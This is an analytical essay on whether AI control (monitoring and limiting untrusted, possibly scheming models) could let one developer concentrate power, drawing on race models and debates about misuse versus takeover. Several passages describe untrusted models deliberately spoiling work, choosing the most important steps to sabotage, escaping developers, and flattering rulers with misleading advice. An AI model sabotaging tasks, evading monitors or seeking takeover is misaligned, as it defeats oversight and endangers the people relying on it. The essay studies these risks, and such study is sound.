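# Could Containing Untrusted AI Models Concentrate Power in One Developer?

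## What containment is and how it might concentrate power

AI containment, which researchers call AI control, is a set of limits and monitoring that lets people use an AI model safely even if the model is working against them. Developers would apply it to an untrusted model, meaning one they cannot be sure is free of harmful aims of its own. Although its purpose is safety, effective containment also lets a company get work out of a model that a more cautious company would shelve. That extra work might give the company a lasting advantage over its rivals, and perhaps over governments, but only if several separate claims are true.

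Suppose a jewellery workshop hires a gifted goldsmith whom the owner suspects of stealing. She weighs the gold each morning and evening, keeps the keys to the safe herself, and pays a second goldsmith to inspect the finished pieces. These checks limit her losses if he is dishonest, though they don't make him honest. She can sell his rings, while the workshop across the street, which refuses to employ suspects, has none like them. The checks also slow his work. For an AI model, the share of its potential output lost because of containment is called the usefulness cost.

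Finding an honest goldsmith would correspond to alignment, which means making a model actually pursue the goals its developers intend. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* contrasts this with the work of Redwood, a research group that conservatively assumes models are already scheming against human interests and asks how to stay safe anyway. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might also control a misaligned model. They caution that how strong the measures must be depends on how capable the model is, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a highly capable one.

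### Why use a model that nobody trusts

A model is "untrusted" when its developer doesn't know whether it is safe, and that uncertainty may last a long time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of human control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that grades the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test responsibly. A frontier developer, a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability, could therefore have a very productive model and no good way to establish whether it is safe. The developer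 can shelve the model, use it as if it were safe, or contain it.

Much of the use would take place inside the company. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, whether or not it ever sells the model, and leading developers already work this way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from mere development because an internally deployed system already performs tasks and creates value. It also notes that internal models often carry fewer restrictions than the versions customers see. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The restrictions on a public product mostly stop users from harming others. Containment protects the company from the model, so a strictly contained model could still do whatever an employee asked.

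The most valuable internal use is probably AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI researchers are the scarcest and highest-value labour a frontier developer has. A company that could automate their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Unlike most other uses, automating AI research also creates a research feedback loop, in which a model speeds up the work of building a better model, which then does better research.

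To give a sense of scale, Stix and colleagues work through a hypothetical case. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and they take it to improve threefold a year, so that after t years it stands at

E(t) = E₀ × 3^t

where E₀ is the starting level. Now suppose that an internal model raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9. The time the company needs for one ordinary year of progress solves 9^t = 3, which gives t = 1/2, or six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress. Since 9 is 3 squared, it is really a doubling of speed.) A rival that starts level and stays at the old pace is a year behind after one year and two years behind after two. The calculation leaves out the usefulness cost. It also holds the speed-up fixed, although with a working feedback loop each new model would raise it again.

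Research also requires giving an AI system the widest access, including to computing power, the company's code, and perhaps the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues note that wider access makes a system better at hard tasks and harder to oversee. Research is therefore both the use a developer wants most and the riskiest one if the model has aims of its own, so containment would matter far more there than for drafting emails.

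### Three meanings of concentrated power

"Control" is an ambiguous word in this debate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. For example, a developer might control its model while everyone else loses their say over how the developer uses it.

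"Concentrating power" has a similar problem, because it can refer to at least three outcomes:

- A capability lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its rivals' best, measured in time or in performance.
- Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing its customers.
- Political control is the ability to make or block decisions that properly belong to governments, courts and voters.

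Having the most capable model and having market power don't always go together. A developer six months ahead has little market power if customers find the second-best model good enough, and a developer that never sells its best model has no customers for it. A firm can also hold market power with an inferior product, through long contracts or because switching is expensive.

Both of these are further still from political control. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that having really good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, and it describes three ways to gain that control. A person or small group could use AI to seize power unlawfully. They could also become rich enough to sway or bypass institutions, or damage other people's ability to understand events and act together. Stix and colleagues add that political power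 could shift to a company without anyone intending it, if a government comes to depend on that company's AI for critical operations.

How concentrated the power is also depends on who within the developer can use the models. Stix and colleagues consider internal models open to the whole staff, to selected teams, or to a few people at the top. In the last case, a handful of executives would hold the power, and most of the company's employees would be excluded. Containment guards against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans for their own aims. But if people can control a model, some of them could also misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this trade-off as a dilemma.

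The most extreme outcome would be a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals and lawful checks if it chose to. The idea comes mostly from writing about states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligent AI would gain overwhelming military and economic superiority over the rest of the world. People who hold this view assume that the operators can keep such an AI under control. Those who expect human extinction agree with much of this forecast but reject that assumption. If containment worked on superintelligent AI, it would be one way for operators to keep control without solving alignment.

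People disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates of racing imagine some level of capability at which an AI system beats anyone whose system is even one level weaker. If progress is more continuous, the leader would need to be many steps ahead, which is hard to achieve while rivals are also advancing.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for worrying that containment could concentrate power runs as follows.

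1. Containment makes usable a model that the developer would otherwise shelve.
2. The developer keeps most of the gain.
3. The gain grows faster than rivals catch up.
4. The lead becomes lasting market or political power.
5. No outside body can detect or stop this in time.

The conclusion is weaker if any step fails. For illustration, if each step has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The outcome also depends on which step fails. If step 4 fails, one developer still has a capability lead. If only step 5 fails, power begins to concentrate, but someone outside can intervene. Later sections cover the evidence for the steps, which is of different kinds.

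Only step 1 is specific to containment. Steps 2 to 5 would also apply to a powerful model that its developer had good reason to trust, so evidence for them cannot by itself show that containment adds to the danger. Step 1 depends on what the developer would have done without containment. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI could limit power concentration, partly because companies would deploy less and partly because someone trying to seize power might worry that the AI would turn on them. Containment could weaken both restraints. But a reckless developer would have used the model anyway, so containment lowers that developer's output in the short run.

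Step 2 has two parts. The first is how much usefulness the model loses when contained. Suppose an untrusted model could do the work of 1,000 researchers and the developer's best trusted model could do the work of 500. If containment removes 30% of the untrusted model's usefulness, it does the work of 700, a gain of 200 over the trusted model. If containment removes 50%, there is no gain. The second part is leakage. Sales give customers a share of the benefit, employees change jobs, and thieves may copy the model. Rivals may also learn to contain their own untrusted models, and if every developer can do this, it gives none of them a lead. Not selling the model would stop some of this leakage. Stix and colleagues expect developers in a winner-takes-all race to have reason to hold models back, because competitors can use whatever is on the open market.

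Step 3 requires a developer to keep improving faster than its rivals, so it depends heavily on the research feedback loop. A developer that becomes 40% more productive once, and then improves at the same speed as everyone else, has a fixed head start that rivals can close by spending more. In the dominance view set out by Amadori and colleagues, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen once AI does most of the research. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but also allows that the loop could be weak, or could fade and let rivals catch up.

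People who already hold power resist step 4 because they want to keep their power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against treating concentration as a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts lasting harm has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail.

Step 5 depends first on detection. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Stix and colleagues argue that rapid progress made through software alone could also escape notice, since it would not require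 the large hardware purchases that have so far alerted outsiders. A regulator might also detect the lead but lack the legal power to act, or have that power but learn of the lead only after it had become too large to undo.

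## Conceptual arguments about whether controllable AI invites misuse

A lead in AI capabilities threatens other people only if somebody can direct the model against them. Several writers have therefore asked whether making AI easier to control also makes it easier to misuse. Most of them discuss alignment, because an aligned model carries out its orders. Their conclusions don't automatically apply to containment, which leaves the model's aims unchanged.

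### Obedient AI serves whoever commands it

The philosopher Simon Friederich stated the worry about alignment in 2023. *Misalignment or misuse?* quotes him as saying that a completely aligned system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work. Such intelligence confers great power, and alignment gives that power to the operators. They may be kind at first, but people change and successors take over, and the system would serve a cruel successor just as faithfully. Legal limits on its use would help only while the operators obeyed them, since the system would not resist an order to break the law.

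According to this argument, the danger from alignment also lasts longer than the danger from misalignment, because researchers might solve misalignment permanently, while people could misuse an obedient AGI for as long as it exists.

Developers could in principle build AI that pursues good ends instead of following orders. But Seth Herd, who writes about alignment strategy, predicts in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first AGIs will follow orders, because the people who run AGI projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to an average of everyone's.

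In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung compare Friederich's worry with the more familiar one about AI takeover. They argue that a misaligned AGI would probably seek power, since power and resources help with almost any goal, and might be strong enough to dominate humanity. An aligned AGI would give that strength to a few people, who might use it to rule everyone else. Alignment therefore reduces the first danger but adds to the second, because people trying to seize power need an AGI that reliably carries out their orders rather than ignoring or subverting them.

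Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the dilemma follows from the definition of alignment, because the result depends on which group's goals the AGI serves. Members of that group can use the AGI against anyone outside it, whose aims have no weight. If the group is a company's board, nearly everyone is outside it. But if it includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it and the argument from the definition fails. They find this only somewhat reassuring, because in practice anyone with deep enough access to a model can retrain it to serve a smaller group.

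The risk of misuse also depends on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned system also adopts their new goals when they change. If a chief executive wants a model to raise profits in March but wants its help deceiving the board in September, the statically aligned model would still be working on profits, while the dynamically aligned one would help with the deception. Static alignment therefore makes long schemes harder to carry out, but it also leaves a model misaligned when its operators change their minds for good reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind today's techniques produce.

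Misuse by a model's designers matters more for the concentration of power than misuse by its users. Users start with a finished model and try to get harmful help from it. They may do terrible harm, but this does not give the developer more power. Designers can change the model itself, using the same techniques that gave it acceptable goals. A government could force them to do so, and a thief who copied the model's parameters would have much the same ability.

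Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. One family of techniques makes a model more helpful and honest by training it on judgements of its answers from people or another AI. A malicious person benefits from such a model as much as anyone else. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, one of these techniques, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train. An AGI with firmly held good goals might refuse to take part in misuse, but few people want to buy an assistant that resists instructions. Many safety researchers also want systems that humans can correct, and humans can usually repurpose such systems too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call the matter speculative.

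### Whether containment escapes the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for containment. In their conclusion, they call AI control methods a promising way to reduce the trade-off and suggest that these methods could draw on information about who uses which systems and how. They add that the methods would be hard to put into practice without other downsides. They discuss this exception in only a couple of sentences of a long paper, so it needs more testing.

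There is a good case for containment. It seems to fit the research Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want, which would lower the risk of AI takeover without giving people fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. Containment does not make a model loyal, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* counts an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders among its three main risk factors. Containment also restricts what a model may do, so a strictly contained model is poorly suited to running a surveillance system or commanding drones. Monitoring also records what people asked for, as well as what the model did.

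However, the owner sets the limits and can lift them for herself. In the jewellery workshop from the previous section, weighing the gold every evening catches a goldsmith who steals, but it doesn't stop the owner from asking him to melt down stolen rings.

The limits on an untrusted model also protect its developer, so lifting them exposes the developer to harm from the model. This risk deters only the kinds of misuse that require the model to act without supervision. It would be a strong deterrent if the developer had to lift every limit at once, but the developer can keep the rules that protect it from the model (no unmonitored actions, no access to the model's own training) and drop only those that protect other people from the developer, such as a rule against planning disinformation campaigns.

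A further problem concerns reliability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a misaligned AGI would be hard to misuse because its operators could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. Containment is a way of getting reliable work from a model regardless of its aims. Suppose an untrusted model deliberately spoils 5% of its work, and the company's checks catch nine in ten of the spoiled pieces. Of every 1,000 pieces, 950 are sound and 5 spoiled ones slip through, so only about 0.5% of the accepted work is bad. The chance that a plan with 200 steps contains no spoiled step is then

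(950/955)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

compared with 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000, without the checks. These figures flatter containment, since a hostile model would choose the steps that mattered most instead of spoiling work at random. Still, they show that good checks can supply much of the reliability that an unaligned model lacks.

Checks work best when somebody can inspect the model's work before using it, as with code, an experiment or a written analysis. They work less well when the model has to act quickly among people who are reacting to it. Most AI research can be inspected first, but a coup would require a lot of quick action. The exemption therefore seems fairly sound if a developer tries to seize power directly with a contained model, but much weaker if the model does research and the developer uses the resulting lead to gain power more slowly. Some supporters of containment hope that untrusted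 models will help solve alignment. If that worked, the developer could use a disloyal model to build an obedient successor, and Friederich's argument would apply fully to that successor.

Containment could also reduce misuse by ordinary staff while leaving executives almost as free to misuse models as before, unless other rules bind them. A mid-level employee who wants to misuse a model cannot change its permissions, and colleagues may read the logs. An executive may be able to change the permissions, decide who reads the logs and choose how long to keep them.

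### The case against all controllable AI

*The Alignment Trap*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the complaint to all safety work that makes AI more controllable. Even the harshest dictators have depended on other people, who can be disloyal, badly informed or slow to coordinate, and AI could remove these natural limits. In the essay's main scenario, a government adopts "safe" AI for surveillance. The systems improve its propaganda, predict dissent and manage resources, while human officials supply strategy and legitimacy. The regime becomes better at staying in power without any AI taking over.

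The essay also argues that controllable AI is more commercially valuable, so each advance in safety attracts investment and speeds up AI development.

One reader objected that if humans fail to control AI, the AI will hold the power, and that most of the essay's reasoning applies equally to an AI seeking power for itself. Another doubted the economic argument, arguing that at least one company will advance about as fast as it can anyway, so better control mostly adds safety. A third thought the size of the problem depends on how far defenders' AI lags behind attackers' AI. If capabilities grow gradually, the gap stays small and defenders have the advantage of numbers, but explosive growth would make the gap large.

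The objection that power would pass to the AI is a strong argument against abandoning safety research. It applies less to containment used by a cautious company, which might otherwise shelve the model, leaving neither the model nor the company with any gain. The reply that someone will race ahead regardless assumes that the leading developer is reckless, but containment would help that developer avoid accidents that might otherwise have slowed it down.

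The essay suggests that researchers should consider keeping alignment and safety work private, as many already advise for capabilities work, so that would-be dictators cannot pick up the methods. For containment, this remedy could backfire. If one developer keeps the method to itself, its rivals must either shelve their untrusted models or take risks that it avoids. Secrecy would therefore strengthen step 2 of the argument. Sharing the method would weaken that step, but it could also let more companies run dangerous models.

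### Who learns about the incidents

Containment also affects what people outside the company find out. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Kulveit argues that containment might make catastrophe more likely by keeping early incidents small and private, though he presents this as a guess about how events will unfold.

Kulveit argues that the world already resists takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. A misaligned AI that escaped from its developer would therefore usually fail to take over, but it would do enough damage to alarm the public, and governments might then force companies to take alignment seriously. If containment stops the same AI inside the company, Kulveit expects the company to issue a bland announcement that its safety systems worked as designed, since it would have a strong incentive to play down how bad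 things could have been. Containment would thus remove the medium-sized warnings and leave only warnings too small to change anything, or a full takeover.

He supports his argument with two comparisons. In aviation, states acted on some dangers only after people had died, although specialists already knew of the faults. He also imagines a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe, build near the river and suffer more when the fifty-year flood comes. One reader objected on moral grounds that the dam example means leaving existing houses unprotected because of a mistake that other people might make later.

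A reader who replied in more detail thinks it would be surprising if the best way to learn about dangerous behaviour were to avoid looking for it. Most of the serious things a misaligned model might do inside a company would leave no trace outside, so without monitoring nobody would find out. The reader also expects few public disasters until AI systems have a realistic chance of taking over, by which time a warning would come too late. If that is right, containment prevents few useful warnings, because few would have occurred without it.

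The reply is convincing about how much evidence containment produces, but less convincing about who receives it. Kulveit asked whether the "we" receiving it was the public or a company's safety team, and the other writer conceded that it was the company. Kulveit doubts that a company would shut down if it caught its own model in sabotage. The disagreement is therefore about what a developer would do with evidence of sabotage that nobody else had.

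Private knowledge of incidents also weakens outside checks in cases where no AI is close to taking over. Suppose a regulator considers a company's model equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Suppose too that an uncontained dangerous model has a 60% chance of causing a public incident within a year, while a safe one causes none. After a quiet year, the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous should fall from 50% to

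0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29%

If containment keeps nine in ten of those incidents private, the chance of a public one falls to 6%. After a year without a public incident, the estimate is 0.94 / (0.94 + 1), or about 48%. The regulator has learned almost nothing, even though the company may have recorded a dozen attempts at sabotage.

This gap in knowledge is also worth money, so a developer could have a commercial reason to stay silent about its incidents as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. A developer learns from them which tasks it can safely give an untrusted model and how much the limits reduce the model's usefulness. A rival without that experience would have to repeat the experiments. Telling a regulator might lead to restrictions, and telling the public would reveal that the developer has a model strong enough to be worth containing.

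Monitoring does create records that an inspector could request. A developer that took no precautions might have no record of its model's behaviour, or of what its executives had asked the model to do. Whether containment helps or hurts step 5 therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can obtain the records. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more generally that social arrangements affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on who has access, what else they own and who is watching them.

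### Rule by an AI or rule by a few people

If containment lowers the risk of AI takeover but raises the risk of a human power grab, its value depends partly on which would be worse. Some people would reject that choice. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning. Eight speakers in it treated AI as a tool with no will of its own and saw human misuse as the danger to civilisation. Seven warned that a few actors could use superintelligence to impose permanent authoritarian control. People who hold the tool view have little reason to worry about containment in particular, because a tool with no aims of its own does not need containing, and so step 1 of the argument adds nothing.

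Other writers expect extreme concentration even if AI is aligned. According to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat any opposition, so the probable result is a global dictatorship, even if a democracy builds the ASI. That would be a drastic change from today. 80,000 Hours notes that although almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, power is still fairly spread out, since no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

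One contributor to *A question I was thinking about the other evening*, an online discussion about whom to trust more, compares the worst cases of rule by AI and rule by humans. The contributor argues that an AI in charge would probably kill everyone, though if it did not, the future might be quite pleasant. Human rulers are much less likely to kill everyone else, but they are often comfortable living in luxury while most people do badly. The contributor adds that people under the worst governments today can at least in theory rise up together, but sufficiently advanced AI might end that possibility whether a human or the AI itself was in charge.

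Herd is guardedly optimistic about human rule. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that historical tyrants are a poor guide because none of them was secure. They feared rivals and needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people have more empathy than sadism, so a typical ruler would become kinder over decades of safety and honest advice. He puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible at 1–10%. He stresses that he is very uncertain and would prefer to delay building AGI.

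Herd's case also rests on his fear that if many people each had an AGI that could improve itself and invent weapons, the most vicious of them might strike first and win. He doubts that defence would keep up in every area, and thinks that preventing attacks would require total surveillance, which would also concentrate power. He exempts current and near-future open-weight models from this argument because wide access to them could well make the world safer.

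The critic cousin_it, who debated the question with Herd, argued that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them, citing King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrific to the Congolese. On this view, a ruler who didn't need other people might neglect them, replace them with creatures he liked better, or choose a flattering AI over an honest one. Another reader accused Herd of wishful thinking, because powerful people have often done great harm for a small profit or pleasure. Herd answered that he was describing a world where profit no longer matters, and that even people with few principles usually have some goodwill.

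Cousin_it's point about flattery seems the most damaging, because Herd relies on honest advice to improve the ruler over time, and a ruler who chooses his own adviser can pick one that never contradicts him. The probabilities are also one person's judgement about an unprecedented situation, and Herd says he found almost no other careful work on it.

Even if Herd is right, very little of his optimism applies to containment, because he assumes perfect security and a loyal, truthful superintelligence. A leader whose power came from a contained, untrusted model would have neither. She would have reason to fear the model, her rivals and any employee who could change its permissions, and the model's advice might be designed to mislead her. Herd says people behave worst when they are threatened and competing, so her rule would resemble the insecure dictatorships of the past more than the safe one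 he imagines.

### The missing quantities

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a safety technique which raises misuse risk may still be worth using, depending on the size of each effect. Let a be the amount by which containment lowers the probability of AI takeover, and b the amount by which it raises the probability of a lasting human power grab. Let T and H be the harm done by each. Leaving aside its other effects, containment lowers the expected harm if

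a × T > b × H

Suppose containment cuts the chance of a takeover from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of a power grab from 2% to 5%, so that a is 4 percentage points and b is 3. Containment is then worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if a power grab is more than a third worse than a takeover. If b were 5 points, containment would do more harm than good even if the outcomes were equally bad.

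Philosophical arguments can help estimate T and H, for instance by addressing whether extinction is worse than permanent oppression, but not a or b. Those depend on how well containment works, how large a lead it creates, how often such a lead turns into political power, and what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer would have used the model without safeguards, a is probably large, and b may even be negative because containment slows the developer down. If it would have shelved the model, a is negative, since even a well-contained model carries more risk of takeover than one that nobody runs. Containment then raises both risks, and the useful work it makes possible has to justify them.

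## Formal models of how large a lead containment could create

Nobody has measured how large a lead containment would create, but economists have modelled AI races and AI that speeds up AI research. They weren't studying containment, but most of their models assume that safety slows a developer down. That is close to the loss of usefulness that containment causes, so the models need only small changes to help estimate the lead.

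### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race simple enough to work out by hand. (A journal version followed in 2016.) In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

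c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing to another team is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, the most reckless team has a good chance of winning.

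Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But its AI also becomes riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss are equal:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

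With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% comes from a published scenario, so the rise in risk as labs are added is more informative than the exact figures. In both models disaster is less likely with fewer developers, which is a problem for anyone who also worries about concentrated power.

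In the simple race, the risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader must give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead of a close runner-up. Extra teams generally add to the danger, but they can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

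These results, which seem to favour secrecy, assume that the teams choose only once and never react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each keep developing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither pushes the technology past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, they can end up racing until disaster is certain. More transparency doesn't always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

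When a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, rivals learn about its capabilities later. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it more tempting to break an informal understanding to go slowly. Containment could lengthen the delay by making an AI model valuable long before its developer could release it. But faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain in the paper's formal model, so if containment counts as such progress, it would also make restraint easier.

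### If safety becomes cheaper

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, a unit of safety always costs a unit of score. Let it cost k units instead, so that the score is c − k × s. Dividing by k doesn't change who wins, and it gives

c/k − s

This is the original race with μ/k in place of μ. If containment halves how much safety slows each team, the effect is the same as doubling μ, which always lowers the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity, public capabilities and an initial μ of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%.

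The public version can be extended to a case where only one team has containment, which halves the amount that safety lowers its score. If that team is also 0.3 ahead in capability, it could choose s = 0.3 without containment and still win, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. With containment it can choose s = 0.6, which reduces the chance to 40%. If the trailing team has containment instead, it still loses, because the leader can keep s = 0.3 and match the best score the trailing team could reach. At maximum enmity, then, containment makes the winner safer if the winner has it, but does not change who wins.

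This conclusion assumes that capability is fixed and that teams will become safer when safety is easier to achieve. They might work faster instead.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies do go faster after a safety breakthrough. A company could use the breakthrough to build the same system at lower risk, or a more capable one at the old risk. Competition pushes it towards the more capable system, which in some cases cancels the whole safety gain. However, a company already at the limit of what it can achieve, where further performance is prohibitively expensive, can only become safer. Containment would therefore improve safety most at reckless developers, while a moderately careful developer might use it to take on more dangerous projects.

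Gan quantifies this response. If safety research became 25% more productive and racing labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This shift cancels roughly a quarter of the safety gain and speeds up capability research. If only one developer has the safer method, that extra speed becomes a lead.

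### A worked example

How large might such a lead be? The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Let a speed of 1 be the pace of research without the new AI model, and let m be the pace if the developer uses the model without limits. If containment preserves a share u of the speed-up, then

research speed = 1 + u × (m − 1)

With m = 5 and u = 0.6, speed is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. Firm A contains its model and works at this speed. It starts three months of ordinary research (research at speed 1) ahead of Firm B. How the lead then changes depends on what B does with its own, equally good model.

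| Firm B's choice | Gap after 12 months, in months of ordinary research |
|---|---|
| Shelves its model | A ahead by 31.8 |
| Shelves it, then adopts containment after 3 months | A ahead by 10.2 |
| Contains it from the start | A ahead by 3 |
| Runs it uncontained | B ahead by 16.2, if the model causes no serious harm |

If B shelves its model, A gains 2.4 months of progress on it every month, so A's lead grows from 3 months to 3 + 2.4 × 12 = 31.8 months after a year. If B instead adopts equally good containment after three months, the lead stops growing at 3 + 2.4 × 3 = 10.2 months. B then also works at speed 3.4 and needs only three months to reach A's current position, so A's lead in calendar time is the same as when it started.

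How long A can keep its containment method to itself affects its lead more than how good the method is. Suppose A could contain its model without slowing its research, so that u = 1 and speed is 5, but B copied the method after three months. The gap would stop growing at 15 months of ordinary research, less than half the 31.8 months that A gets from mediocre containment if B never adopts it.

Sharing containment methods equalises the firms' speeds but leaves them racing. Sharing research results does more to slow the race. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and each has reason to go at the pace a common rule would set. In this case, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field lengthens from 18 months to 69. Real publication is slower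 and incomplete, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

The last row of the table is a problem for the five-step argument. A reckless B gains 5 − 3.4 = 1.6 months on A every month and catches up in 3/1.6, or about 1.9 months. If its model had a 10% chance each month of causing harm serious enough to stop the project, B would still have an 82% chance of catching up, but only a 28% chance of lasting the full year.

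Firms that fall behind may be more inclined to gamble like this. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Company boards may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result suggests that A's lead could push B into running its model uncontained.

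Containment shrinks a reckless developer's lead. If A had run its model without limits while B shelved its own, A would have led by the equivalent of 51 months of ordinary research after a year.

The example leaves out the older, trusted models that a firm can still use after shelving its best one. If these double B's speed, the gap after a year falls from 31.8 to 19.8. The example also leaves out leakage to B, which would narrow the gap further. A research gap also doesn't translate directly into market power. In Gan's model of the contest for commercial leadership, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. This suggests that being ahead helps but is far from decisive. However, Gan chose the strength of the effect so that labs in the model would race at an assumed pace, and did not take it from market data.

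The most important omission is that m stays at 5 all year. If A spends the year building better models, its speed-up should grow.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up development work at the company. But a speed-up is not necessarily self-reinforcing, and the formal models are attempts to establish when it would be.

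The key quantity is the returns to software research, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call r. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Dividing the work by the workforce, each doubling takes

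2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. At r = 2 this is 0.71, so the doublings come faster and faster. At r = 1 it is exactly 1 and progress is steady. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The threshold for a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating with no extra chips or people, is therefore r = 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central values of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Most of these estimates have wide error bars that include 1.

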